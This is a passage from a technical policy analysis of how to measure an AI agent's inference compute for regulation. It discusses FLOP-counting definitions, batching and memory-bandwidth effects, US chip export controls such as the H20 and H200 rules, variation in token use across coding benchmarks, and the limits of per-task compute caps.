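Part of the gap between theoretical and executed operations comes from padding. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured what an H100 does while running a model. In a common 16-bit format, the chip multiplies numbers in blocks of 64 rows. When the model generates text for one user, only one row contains a real token, and the chip fills the other 63 with zeros and multiplies them too. In one such multiplication in a small Llama model, the hardware counter recorded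 6.9 percent of peak speed, while useful work accounted for 0.11 percent. The chip therefore executed 64 times the theoretical number of operations, and multiplying peak speed by time would give about 900 times that number. With eight users at once, padding inflates the count only eightfold. When the model processes a long new prompt, the rows are full and the main multiplications average 92 percent of peak speed.

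Software has a similar effect on how long an agent occupies a chip. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that one audio model ran at 0.096 percent of an H100's peak speed when it handled requests one after another, and at 9.95 percent when better software handled many together. Multiplying peak speed by time would therefore count about 100 times as many FLOPs for the same output under the simpler software.

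The table shows the operation count for the 40-round session under several definitions. The last row assumes that the agent has four H100s to itself for an hour, including time spent waiting for tools. The agent needs more than one H100 because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

| What the count includes | FLOPs | Compared with 2N alone |
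|---|---|---|
| 2N for each of 200,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10^16 | 1 |
| 2N and attention | 8.0 × 10^16 | 3 |
| 2N, attention and rejected drafts from a 32-candidate tree | 1.3 × 10^17 | 5 |
| 2N and attention, rereading the whole text every round | 1.3 × 10^18 | 46 |
| Peak speed of four H100s for an hour | 1.4 × 10^19 | about 500 |

### What the guidance on training compute would imply

No official guidance covers the inference compute of agents, but the European Commission has answered several of the same questions for training in its guidelines. It tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Erben and colleagues recommend this too, arguing that precision affects capability only marginally when two models are trained with the same number of FLOPs. The rule would work fairly well for agents, as long as lower precision does not noticeably worsen the model's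 answers.

The guidelines also let developers leave out calculations that they repeat during training to save memory. Rereading a text after deleting its cache is much the same, so by analogy the session would count as 200,000 tokens instead of 4.1 million.

Whether to count discarded work is harder to settle by analogy. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants all 100 counted, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that tries a task 100 times and submits its best attempt. It applies less well to rejected drafts, which make the agent faster but do not improve its answer.

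In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say that exclusions of this kind invite abuse. They want developers to count all the compute they actually use, including multiplications by zero, repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. Their principles are for model development, where the developer controls most of the waste. Applying them to agents would mean counting all 4.1 million tokens and all the padding. The same sentence of output could then count for up to 64 times as much at night, when an agent has the chip to itself, as in the afternoon, when 64 users share it. This closes a loophole, but it makes an agent's legal position depend on how busy the service is.

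### Whether powers of ten absorb the error

A defender of compute rules could reasonably argue that counts of training compute don't need to be exact, since the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent.

In the worked session, the definitions give counts that differ by a factor of about 500. A cap of 10^18 FLOPs per task would allow the session if the service kept its cache and prohibit it if the service did not. The differences are irrelevant under a very high cap, such as Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOPs for a single output, which is about 70 million times the largest figure in the table. The choice of definition therefore matters only for caps low enough to affect what agents do, which are the only caps that would regulate them.

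The defender is right that most of the factor of 500 would disappear if the law chose one definition. For example, the law could count theoretical operations, include attention, weight every number format equally, and assume one pass over each token. Two competent analysts who knew the model's design would then probably agree to well within a factor of two, and even someone who forgot to include attention would be off by only a factor of three in this session.

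However, a theoretical count is hard for outsiders to check. In training, the useful share of peak speed varies only about threefold, so anyone who knows how long the chips ran can estimate the operations fairly well. In inference, the useful share has ranged from the 0.1 percent that Siavashi and colleagues measured to the 76 percent that Pope and colleagues achieved when reading large batches of text. The number of operations performed in the same chip-hours could therefore vary by a factor of several hundred. To verify a reported figure, a regulator would need the provider's token logs and a detailed description of the model.

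## Why equal FLOPs take unequal time and money

Before a chip can calculate with a model's parameters, it has to fetch them from memory. When an agent is generating text, the fetching often takes much longer than the arithmetic, but a FLOP count counts only the arithmetic. Two agents can therefore perform the same number of operations while one occupies the hardware for hundreds of times as long and costs hundreds of times as much.

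### Fetching the parameters

An H100 has only about 50 megabytes of storage close to its arithmetic units, so nearly all of a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes must be read from main memory again on every pass. Each parameter read is used for thousands of tokens when the model processes a prompt, but for only one when it writes for a single user. While writing, the arithmetic units therefore sit idle until the next parameters arrive.

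Services reduce the waste by writing for many users in the same pass. The number of requests in a pass is the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for how it affects the chip time behind each token:

chip time per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the batch size. B is the memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and C is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time to fetch the parameters, divided among the b requests that share them. The second is the time for each request's own arithmetic. Erdil takes the larger term instead of adding them because a chip can fetch some parameters while it calculates with others.

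The two terms are equal when b = pC/(2B). For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, p is 2, C is 10^15 and B is 3.3 × 10^12, so

b = (2 × 10^15) ÷ (2 × 3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 303.

N cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small model and a large one. When it handles a single request, the chip uses 1/303 of its arithmetic speed, or about 0.3 percent. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter model, using Erdil's assumed chip rental price of $2 an hour.

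| Batch size | FLOPs per token | Chip time per token | Share of peak arithmetic | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 42 ms | 0.3% | $24 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 ms | 3% | $2.40 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.42 ms | 33% | $0.24 |
| 303 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.14 ms | 100% | $0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.14 ms | 100% | $0.08 |

Splitting the model between several H100s leaves the chip time unchanged as long as communication takes no time. Up to a batch of 303, an additional request doesn't lengthen the wait for each token, so it adds no cost. Beyond that, each additional request makes every user wait longer, and the cost per token stops falling.

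In the 40-round session from the previous section, the agent reads 180,000 tokens and writes 20,000. Reading takes about 25 seconds of chip time at peak speed, leaving out attention. Writing takes less than 3 seconds in a full batch, but 14 minutes if the agent runs alone on the hardware. Renting the hardware for the whole session therefore costs 1.6 cents in a full batch and 49 cents alone, for the same text and the same FLOPs.

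Commercial services mostly operate between these extremes. Erdil estimated that providers would serve five well-known models in batches of 58 to 247 requests. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an article on export policy, that chips typically use about 10 percent of their arithmetic speed when generating tokens and 30 to 50 percent in training, so a FLOP spent generating tokens takes three to five times as much chip time as one spent on training. Erdil finds a similar ratio between generating tokens and reading input, and notes that OpenAI's output and input prices for GPT-4o differed by about the same factor.

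A regulator could probably tolerate a factor of five. The factor of hundreds arises mainly when someone runs an agent on their own chips, with no other users to share the fetching, and a rule about dangerous uses has to cover that case. The gap is also likely to grow. According to Somala, the arithmetic speed of chips has tripled about every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6 over the same period. If that continues, the batch size needed to keep a chip busy will nearly double every two years.

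### Where larger batches stop helping

Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches, because different tokens in a batch use different experts. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned experts to each token at random, a simplification that Erdil also makes, a batch of 300 tokens would use about 99 percent of the experts. The chips would then have to fetch almost all 1.6 trillion parameters, although each token uses only 49 billion. With 16-bit numbers on H100s, the fetching would take about 33 times as long as the arithmetic. The two would take equal time only at a batch of nearly 10,000 tokens. Counting only active parameters therefore makes the FLOP figure a worse guide to chip time, even though it is the correct way to count FLOPs.

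Batching does not reduce the cost of fetching the key–value cache, which grows with the length of the text. All the requests in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has its own cache, and the chips must fetch that whole cache for every token they write. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, needs a 36-gigabyte cache for one request after 100,000 tokens of text. Once a batch contains more than about seven such requests, the chips spend more time fetching caches than fetching parameters. Fetching the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written, whatever the batch size.

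Attention over cached text uses very little of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Mistral Large 2 performs about 12 FLOPs for each byte of cache, while an H100 could perform about 300 in the time it takes to fetch that byte. The chip therefore reaches at most 4 percent of its peak speed on attention. Older model designs, which perform only one FLOP per byte, stay below 1 percent. Agents accumulate long texts as they work, so they run into this limit more often than chatbots.

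Some newer models do more arithmetic to save memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs, but performs about four times as much arithmetic for attention as a conventional design. Erdil finds that arithmetic can become the bottleneck for such models after as few as 10,000 tokens. FLOPs are then a reasonable guide to chip time, so a FLOP cap would reflect a long-running agent's hardware use fairly well if the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, but badly if it ran on Mistral Large 2.

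### Network delays and customers in a hurry

Chips that share a model have to combine their partial results. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 320 per token in a model with 80 layers. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's software, and launching the next calculation takes about 4 more. These delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, during which the chips do no useful arithmetic. Eight H100s need about 5.3 milliseconds to fetch the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the delays are a large part of the total time.

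Adding chips reduces the time spent fetching parameters from memory but increases the time chips spend exchanging data, so every model has a maximum speed. In Erdil's calculations, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit parameters reaches 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, and more chips would slow it down. On V100s, a much older Nvidia chip, it reaches 105 tokens per second with 102 chips. The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as the V100, but the model's maximum speed is less than 50 percent higher.

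Memory bandwidth doesn't perfectly predict speed either. Groq's chips can move up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times as much as an H100, but the fastest Groq service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips. Erdil expects that for short texts, doubling memory bandwidth alone would reduce the wait per token by 20 percent or less.

Providers also have to decide how much speed to sell. Smaller batches and more chips per model make each customer's tokens arrive sooner, but every token then takes more chip time. Erdil models customers as choosing the service with the highest value of

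(tokens per second)^α ÷ price,

where a larger α means that they care more about speed. An α of about 3 matches the market data, so a customer would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrived twice as fast. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit parameters, the best choice at α = 3 is 69 tokens per second for $0.52 per million tokens. At α = 4, it is 83 tokens per second for $0.70. The second customer pays 35 percent more for the same number of FLOPs per token. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens would finish in about four minutes instead of nearly five.

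### How the H20 met the export limits

US export controls on AI chips, which are meant to slow China's development and use of advanced AI, show the problem with relying on arithmetic speed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the first version, in October 2022, banned sales to China of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. The limits covered arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that the H800 matched the banned chip's performance and that the government took until October 2023 to close the loophole. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on H800s.

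The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls for the US Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The revised controls combined TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, but set no limit on memory bandwidth.

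Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The table compares it with the H100 and the H100's successor, the H200. The speeds come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), and the memory figures for the first two chips come from Somala. The last column comes from Erdil's formula with 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Batch at which the terms balance |
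|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 37 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.4 TB/s | 291 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 18 percent more memory bandwidth. For one request to a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters, the formula gives 17.5 milliseconds of chip time per token on the H20 and 20.6 on the H100, which fits the roughly 20 percent advantage that Somala reports for the H20. Once the chips process more than about 44 short requests at a time, the H100 becomes faster, and with very large batches it is 6.7 times as fast. Larger batches help the H100 much less when texts are long and the chips spend most of their time fetching caches.

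The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory. IFP says Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance for the H200, partly because its memory can hold the caches of more requests. Rental prices show that buyers value arithmetic and memory bandwidth separately. On IFP's figures, an H200 server costs 44 percent more per unit of 8-bit arithmetic than a server with the newer B200, but only 6 percent more per unit of memory bandwidth. The H200 server is clearly a worse deal when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it usually is in training, but the two cost about the same for writing text.

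Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. In December 2024, the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in these chips, but RAND noted that companies could still export it inside an H20. By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more H20s for over $16 billion, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. IFP proposed extending the controls to cover memory bandwidth. In April, the US government stopped the shipments under an existing rule on chips for supercomputers. City Journal reports that the government approved H20 exports again in August, but Chinese regulators then blocked imports.

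Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, argues that the original limits had worked, because a country that can buy only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model with them, which is what the controls were meant to prevent. IFP replies that inference has become part of development, because companies use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* focuses more on deployment, since a large supply of H20s would let China run many more autonomous agents at once. Leicht's argument is a fair defense of TPP as a limit on training, but it gives no reason to use TPP to regulate agents, which the H20 runs very well.

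### Adding a second limit

The US has since added memory bandwidth to its export controls, although it did so while loosening them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, ended the presumption that BIS would deny a license to export certain chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000 on IFP's figures. The bandwidth limit would exclude from this review a chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and the B200's memory bandwidth, which would qualify on TPP alone.

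This works well for rating chips. Bandwidth and TPP are fixed properties of a product, and the rule requires an independent US laboratory to check a sample from each shipment before export. The rule also caps a chip's sales to China at half of its US sales. BIS counts these sales in TPP alone, which does no harm because the cap applies to sales of the same product in both countries. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that the cap would allow up to 850,000 H200s. CNAS considers the other safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, since sellers can't control who uses the chips once they are in China.

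Even this definition has a gap, because BIS counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the type of memory in Nvidia's chips. Groq's chips get their 80 terabytes per second from a different type, SRAM, so that bandwidth would count as zero. Each of these chips holds only about 230 megabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 600 of them at 16 bits, which makes them awkward to use but not slow. BIS could fix the definition, but it would have to keep up with chip designers, as it did after the H800 and the H20.

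The newest rule covers how chips are used and returns to a single measure. BIS (2026) issued it in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau. Data centers that operate as a single system count together. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

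A data center with about 757 H100s has a capacity of twelve million TPP. One with the same number of H200s has the same capacity but can produce up to twice as much text. Adding a limit on memory bandwidth would correct this by distinguishing between the two.

### Metering an agent with two measures

The correction does not work for agents. Suppose a customer uses 757 H200s to run agents on a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters and short texts. Each chip could generate 69 tokens per second for a single agent, or for each of 206 agents at once. The data center could therefore run anywhere from 757 agents to about 156,000 with the same TPP and memory bandwidth. A rule on agents would have to measure what each agent used rather than rely on ratings of what the hardware can do.

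A regulator could do that by counting the bytes fetched for each agent as well as its FLOPs, but requests in a batch share the parameters. If the meter divides the 16-bit model's 140 gigabytes among them, a token counts for 140 gigabytes when an agent runs alone and less than half a gigabyte in a batch of 303. The agent's total then depends on how busy the service is, as it does when padding counts. If the meter instead counts the full 140 gigabytes for every token, traffic no longer matters, but the byte count adds almost nothing to the FLOP count, because a regulator could calculate both from the same token log. Fetching 16-bit parameters takes 2N bytes per token and calculating with them takes 2N FLOPs, so the two numbers are always equal. The bytes of cache are likewise a fixed fraction of the FLOPs for attention in any given model, one byte for every 12 FLOPs in Mistral Large 2.

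Chip time is a better candidate because it includes arithmetic, memory and network delays and tracks cost closely, but it also varies the most for the same work. The 40-round session takes 28 seconds of chip time in full batches and almost 15 minutes on private hardware. A cap of 100 chip-seconds per task would let the session finish in full batches but stop it about a tenth of the way through on private hardware, even though the agent would have taken the same actions up to that point. Customers who paid for faster tokens would also reach the cap sooner. The cap would therefore push users toward large shared services, which can monitor their customers, but regulators who want this could require the use of such services directly.

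## How much consumption varies between models, tasks and runs

The 40-round session in the earlier examples has a fixed length, so its counts differed only depending on how a service ran it or how someone measured it. Real agents choose how many rounds to take, which files to read and how long to reason, so the same request can lead to a short session or a very long one. The length of the session depends heavily on the model.

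### Sixteen thousand coding runs

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source software. Each model attempted each task four times with the same scaffolding, for a total of 16,000 runs. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle that a model answers in a single response.

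Most of this is input, because the scaffolding sends the model the whole history again in every round. The 40-round session would therefore be billed for 4.1 million tokens, although its text is only 200,000 tokens long. A key–value cache lets the model skip most of the reprocessing, so the gap in FLOPs is much smaller than the gap in tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports that a newer model, Kimi K3, got about 96 percent of its input from the cache and that output made up 2.7 percent of all tokens, so the model had to process only about 6 percent of the billed tokens. Leaving attention aside, multiplying all the billed tokens by 2N would give about 16 times too many FLOPs.

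The models' token use differed widely on the same tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues attribute the ranking to the models' habits rather than to persistence on hard problems, because it was much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and on the 100 that none solved. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file. The gap was wider on the tasks that none solved, because GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on those than on the tasks that all eight solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

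Token use varied even more between tasks than between models. Of the 500 tasks, the one that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, averaged over models and runs. Longer tasks use far more. *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of long software tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens per run in its first trials, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026).

Task difficulty may be a poor basis for setting compute limits. Professional developers estimated how long each SWE-bench task would take a person, and these estimates only weakly predicted token use. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. About 7 percent of the tasks that developers expected to finish in 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

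The agents were not much better at predicting their own consumption. Bai and colleagues let them inspect the code and run tests before estimating, but the correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Two older versions of Claude Sonnet used more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task.

### Thirty times or 1.34 times

Bai and colleagues report that runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Smékal reports a spread of 1.34 for reruns. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

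Smékal gave Kimi K3 five tasks from the same benchmark, described each in twelve ways, and ran every description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 2,700 runs in all. The 1.34 is the median geometric standard deviation of the cost per run, so half of the settings had a wider spread. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of reruns at a setting with the median spread fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and that cost multiplied by 1.34.

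The figure of 30 is the ratio between the highest and lowest consumption among four runs, in the worst case that Bai and colleagues found. Their typical ratio was only about 2. Smékal's spread implies that the largest of four runs is typically about 1.8 times the smallest, so the two studies agree fairly well about ordinary reruns.

The two studies differ at the extremes. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 tasks four times each, which gives 4,000 groups of four runs. If every group had the spread Smékal found, the widest gap within any group would be around 5 or 6 times, so a 30-fold gap means that some combinations of model and task vary far more between runs. That is plausible given the tasks involved. Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five tasks at least 98 percent of the time, and Smékal stopped any run at 120 turns or $4. Bai and colleagues included 100 tasks that every model failed,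 and they found that problems with higher consumption also varied more from run to run.

The length of a model's reasoning also varies between runs when it uses no tools. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models six times on each of 60 competition mathematics questions. The longest reasoning for a question was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and at most 9.7 times as long.

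Consumption also depends on the user's wording and settings. When Smékal cut a full task description down to a short account of the problem, the average cost rose by 30 percent, with increases of 13 percent on one task and 115 percent on another. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort made runs almost five times as expensive. When the agent was told the exact solution and only had to apply it, runs cost between 5 and 19 percent as much as with a full description. An expert who already knows most of the steps could therefore get the same result under a much lower cap than a novice.

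### Why a token is not a common unit

Token counts are easier to obtain than FLOPs, and companies already keep them for billing. Within one model, they are also a good substitute for FLOPs. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) measures compute in reasoning tokens because the two are proportional for a fixed model. But the compute per token differs between models, and so does the amount of text in a token.

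Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that the number of characters per token differed by about 20 to 50 percent for most kinds of text, and by 100 percent for numbers and emojis. A company can also change its tokenizer between versions. Anthropic warned customers that Claude Opus 4.7 would turn the same input into up to 35 percent more tokens than Opus 4.6.

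Token counts vary much more in languages other than English. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compares token counts for the same sentences in 18 languages. Tamil took 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. The model has to process every extra token, so measuring FLOPs instead of tokens does not remove the disparity. Under a FLOP cap, an agent using Llama 3 could process only about an eighth as much text in Tamil as in English. The differences are smaller for programming languages, at most 21 percent between tokenizers.

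The FLOPs behind each token vary more, because they depend on the model's active parameters. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares models for content moderation, lists 18 billion active parameters for GLM-5.3-Flash. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it lists 8 billion for each token the model reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so FLOPs per token can differ by a factor of two even within one model. The table also includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, and uses invented token counts that differ between the three models for the same job. The FLOPs are calculated as if each token passes through the model once, and they leave out attention.

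| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 126,000 | 14,000 | 140,000 | 5.0 × 10^15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.8 × 10^15 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses half as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but 2.8 times as many FLOPs. A cap of 150,000 tokens would stop only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while a cap of 4 × 10^15 FLOPs would stop the other two models and let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash finish.

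OpenAI does not publish the number of active parameters in GPT-5, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model that used the fewest tokens in Bai and colleagues' ranking also used the fewest FLOPs.

### FLOPs, the provider's cost and the customer's price

The amount of computation a model performs, its cost to the provider and the price the customer pays can move in opposite directions. Spending is therefore an unreliable measure of compute, though some proposals use it as a rough stand-in because large bills suggest large computations.

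*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of the gap between FLOPs and cost. Qwen3-4B uses all of its 4 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion. Their scores on a set of school mathematics problems were about one percentage point apart. On one H100, the smaller model produced 12,767 tokens per second and the larger one 4,618. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about 4 cents from the smaller model and 12 cents from the larger one, even though the larger one performs a quarter fewer FLOPs. The exact ratio depends on the software and the batch size, for the reasons in the previous section.

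Prices respond to competition as well as to costs, so they can fall faster than hardware becomes cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, reasoning models went from 83 times the price per token of other models to about half their price within two quarters.

Costs can also rise when the price per token stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but Summerville found in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except on short prompts, for customers who switched to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

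Chen and colleagues compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what the models actually cost on the same questions. In the first version of their study, the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 22 percent. The share rose to 32 percent when they later added tasks for agents. The main reason is that some models produce much longer reasoning, which customers pay for but usually cannot see. On one mathematics question, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer in a similar way, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335. Gemini therefore cost 2.5 times as much, despite its much lower price per token.

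The most extreme reversal, a factor of 28, is less impressive than it sounds because it compares Gemini 3 Flash, which always reasons at length, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which Chen and colleagues ran without extended reasoning. Between models that both reasoned, they found that Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 in one case, although its list price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

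Even a provider with perfect records could not easily make its charges match its costs. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can satisfy three conditions at once when requests share a batch:

- The charges for individual requests add up to the charge for all of them.
- A request's charge does not depend on who else is using the chip.
- Total charges are always proportional to the resources actually used.

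The proof compares serving a group of identical requests together with serving them one at a time. Serving them one at a time uses more resources, but a meter that ignores other traffic has to charge the same total in both cases. Any regulatory meter meant to track chip use would likewise fail to meet at least one of the three conditions.

### What a cap per task would stop

A cap on inference compute per task would most affect models that use a lot of it, which are not necessarily the most capable. Of the eight models Bai and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2 had the highest consumption and the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined strong accuracy with low consumption.

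Suppose a weaker model typically needs 3 × 10^16 FLOPs for a task and a more capable one needs 10^16, and both vary between runs as much as Kimi K3 does. A cap of 3 × 10^16 would stop half of the weaker model's runs but only about 1 in 11,000 of the more capable model's. To let 98 percent of the weaker model's runs finish, the regulator would have to raise the cap to about 5.4 × 10^16, which the more capable model would practically never reach. In practice, more runs use unusually large amounts of compute than a bell curve predicts, so the cap would stop slightly more of them, mostly runs in which the agent was repeating itself without making progress.

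If the more capable model had enough active parameters, however, it would use more FLOPs despite its shorter sessions, and the cap would stop it first. The cap could therefore stop either model first, which is a problem for a rule meant to restrain the most capable agents.

The variation between tasks makes it hard to decide where to set a cap. A cap high enough to allow a legitimate job that uses 27 million tokens would barely restrict the 500 SWE-bench tasks, some of which would take a skilled person more than an hour. Separate caps for easy and hard work would require classifying tasks in advance, and expert ratings of difficulty are too weakly related to consumption to be used for this.

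Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether they would comply. Nobody has a formula like 6ND that predicts the compute of an agent's session, though Smékal offers a partial substitute. Smékal used the costs of four tasks and one 11-cent trial run of a fifth to predict what the fifth would cost under other descriptions and effort settings. The typical error was 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without the trial run. A user would still have to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90 percent of settings. This is good enough for managing a company's spending on routine work, but it helps less with a task that a regulator wants to prevent, since the trial run may already complete it.

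### Totals over many runs

A regulator could instead measure total consumption across many runs. If a customer's agents perform thousands of tasks a month, long and short sessions largely cancel out, so the monthly total varies much less, proportionally, than consumption per session.

Random variation between runs averages out over many runs. A geometric spread of 1.34 means that one run typically differs from the average by about 30 percent. For the total of n independent runs of the same task, the typical difference is about 30 percent divided by the square root of n, which is 3 percent for 100 runs and 0.3 percent for 10,000. Aun and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations based on measurements of real chips. When any requests could share a batch, their standard meter was off by more than 25 percent on the cost of some individual requests, but its error on a customer's whole bill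 never exceeded 5 percent.

Adding up more runs does not remove an error that affects all of them in the same direction. If a formula leaves out attention and gives a third of the correct count for each session, it gives a third of the correct total. Differences between models also remain in the totals. Over nearly 12,000 questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. A regulator who saw only these totals might think that Gemini had answered almost nine times as many questions.

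In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. The heaviest users stayed largely the same throughout, so the totals reflected something stable about how much each engineer relied on agents, but they were a poor guide to results. Among weeks with similar numbers of submitted code changes, token use near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times as high as use near the bottom. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they submitted only about 10 percent more changes.

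Some of the unexplained use probably went to valuable work, such as research and planning, that never produces a code change. Agarwal and colleagues could not separate this work from waste, because the company's log recorded the time and size of each exchange but not its purpose. A regulator who received only compute totals from a cloud provider would have the same trouble telling a harmful project from a harmless one.

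A single agent is noticeable in total consumption only if it uses an enormous amount of compute. For a customer with 10,000 similar runs a month, random variation changes the total by about as much compute as 30 average runs use. An agent that used ten times the normal amount would add the equivalent of nine runs, too little to notice. One that used 100,000 times the normal amount, as in the case that worries Ord, would make the customer's total about eleven times as high. But it would add only 0.01% to the total of a service that handles a billion runs, so the provider would have to report each customer separately for the increase to be visible.

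## How much capability extra inference buys

Even a perfect record of an agent's compute would help a regulator only if it indicated what the agent could do. Training compute gives a rough indication, but inference compute is much less reliable. In tests that British government researchers ran in 2026, using ten times as many tokens raised scores on advanced mathematics problems by about 12 points, while using 600 times as many raised scores on medical questions by only 0.3 points.

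### One multiplier for training

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. If the factor is 3, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOPs this year performs about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs using last year's methods. Measured against last year's methods, this year's model has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

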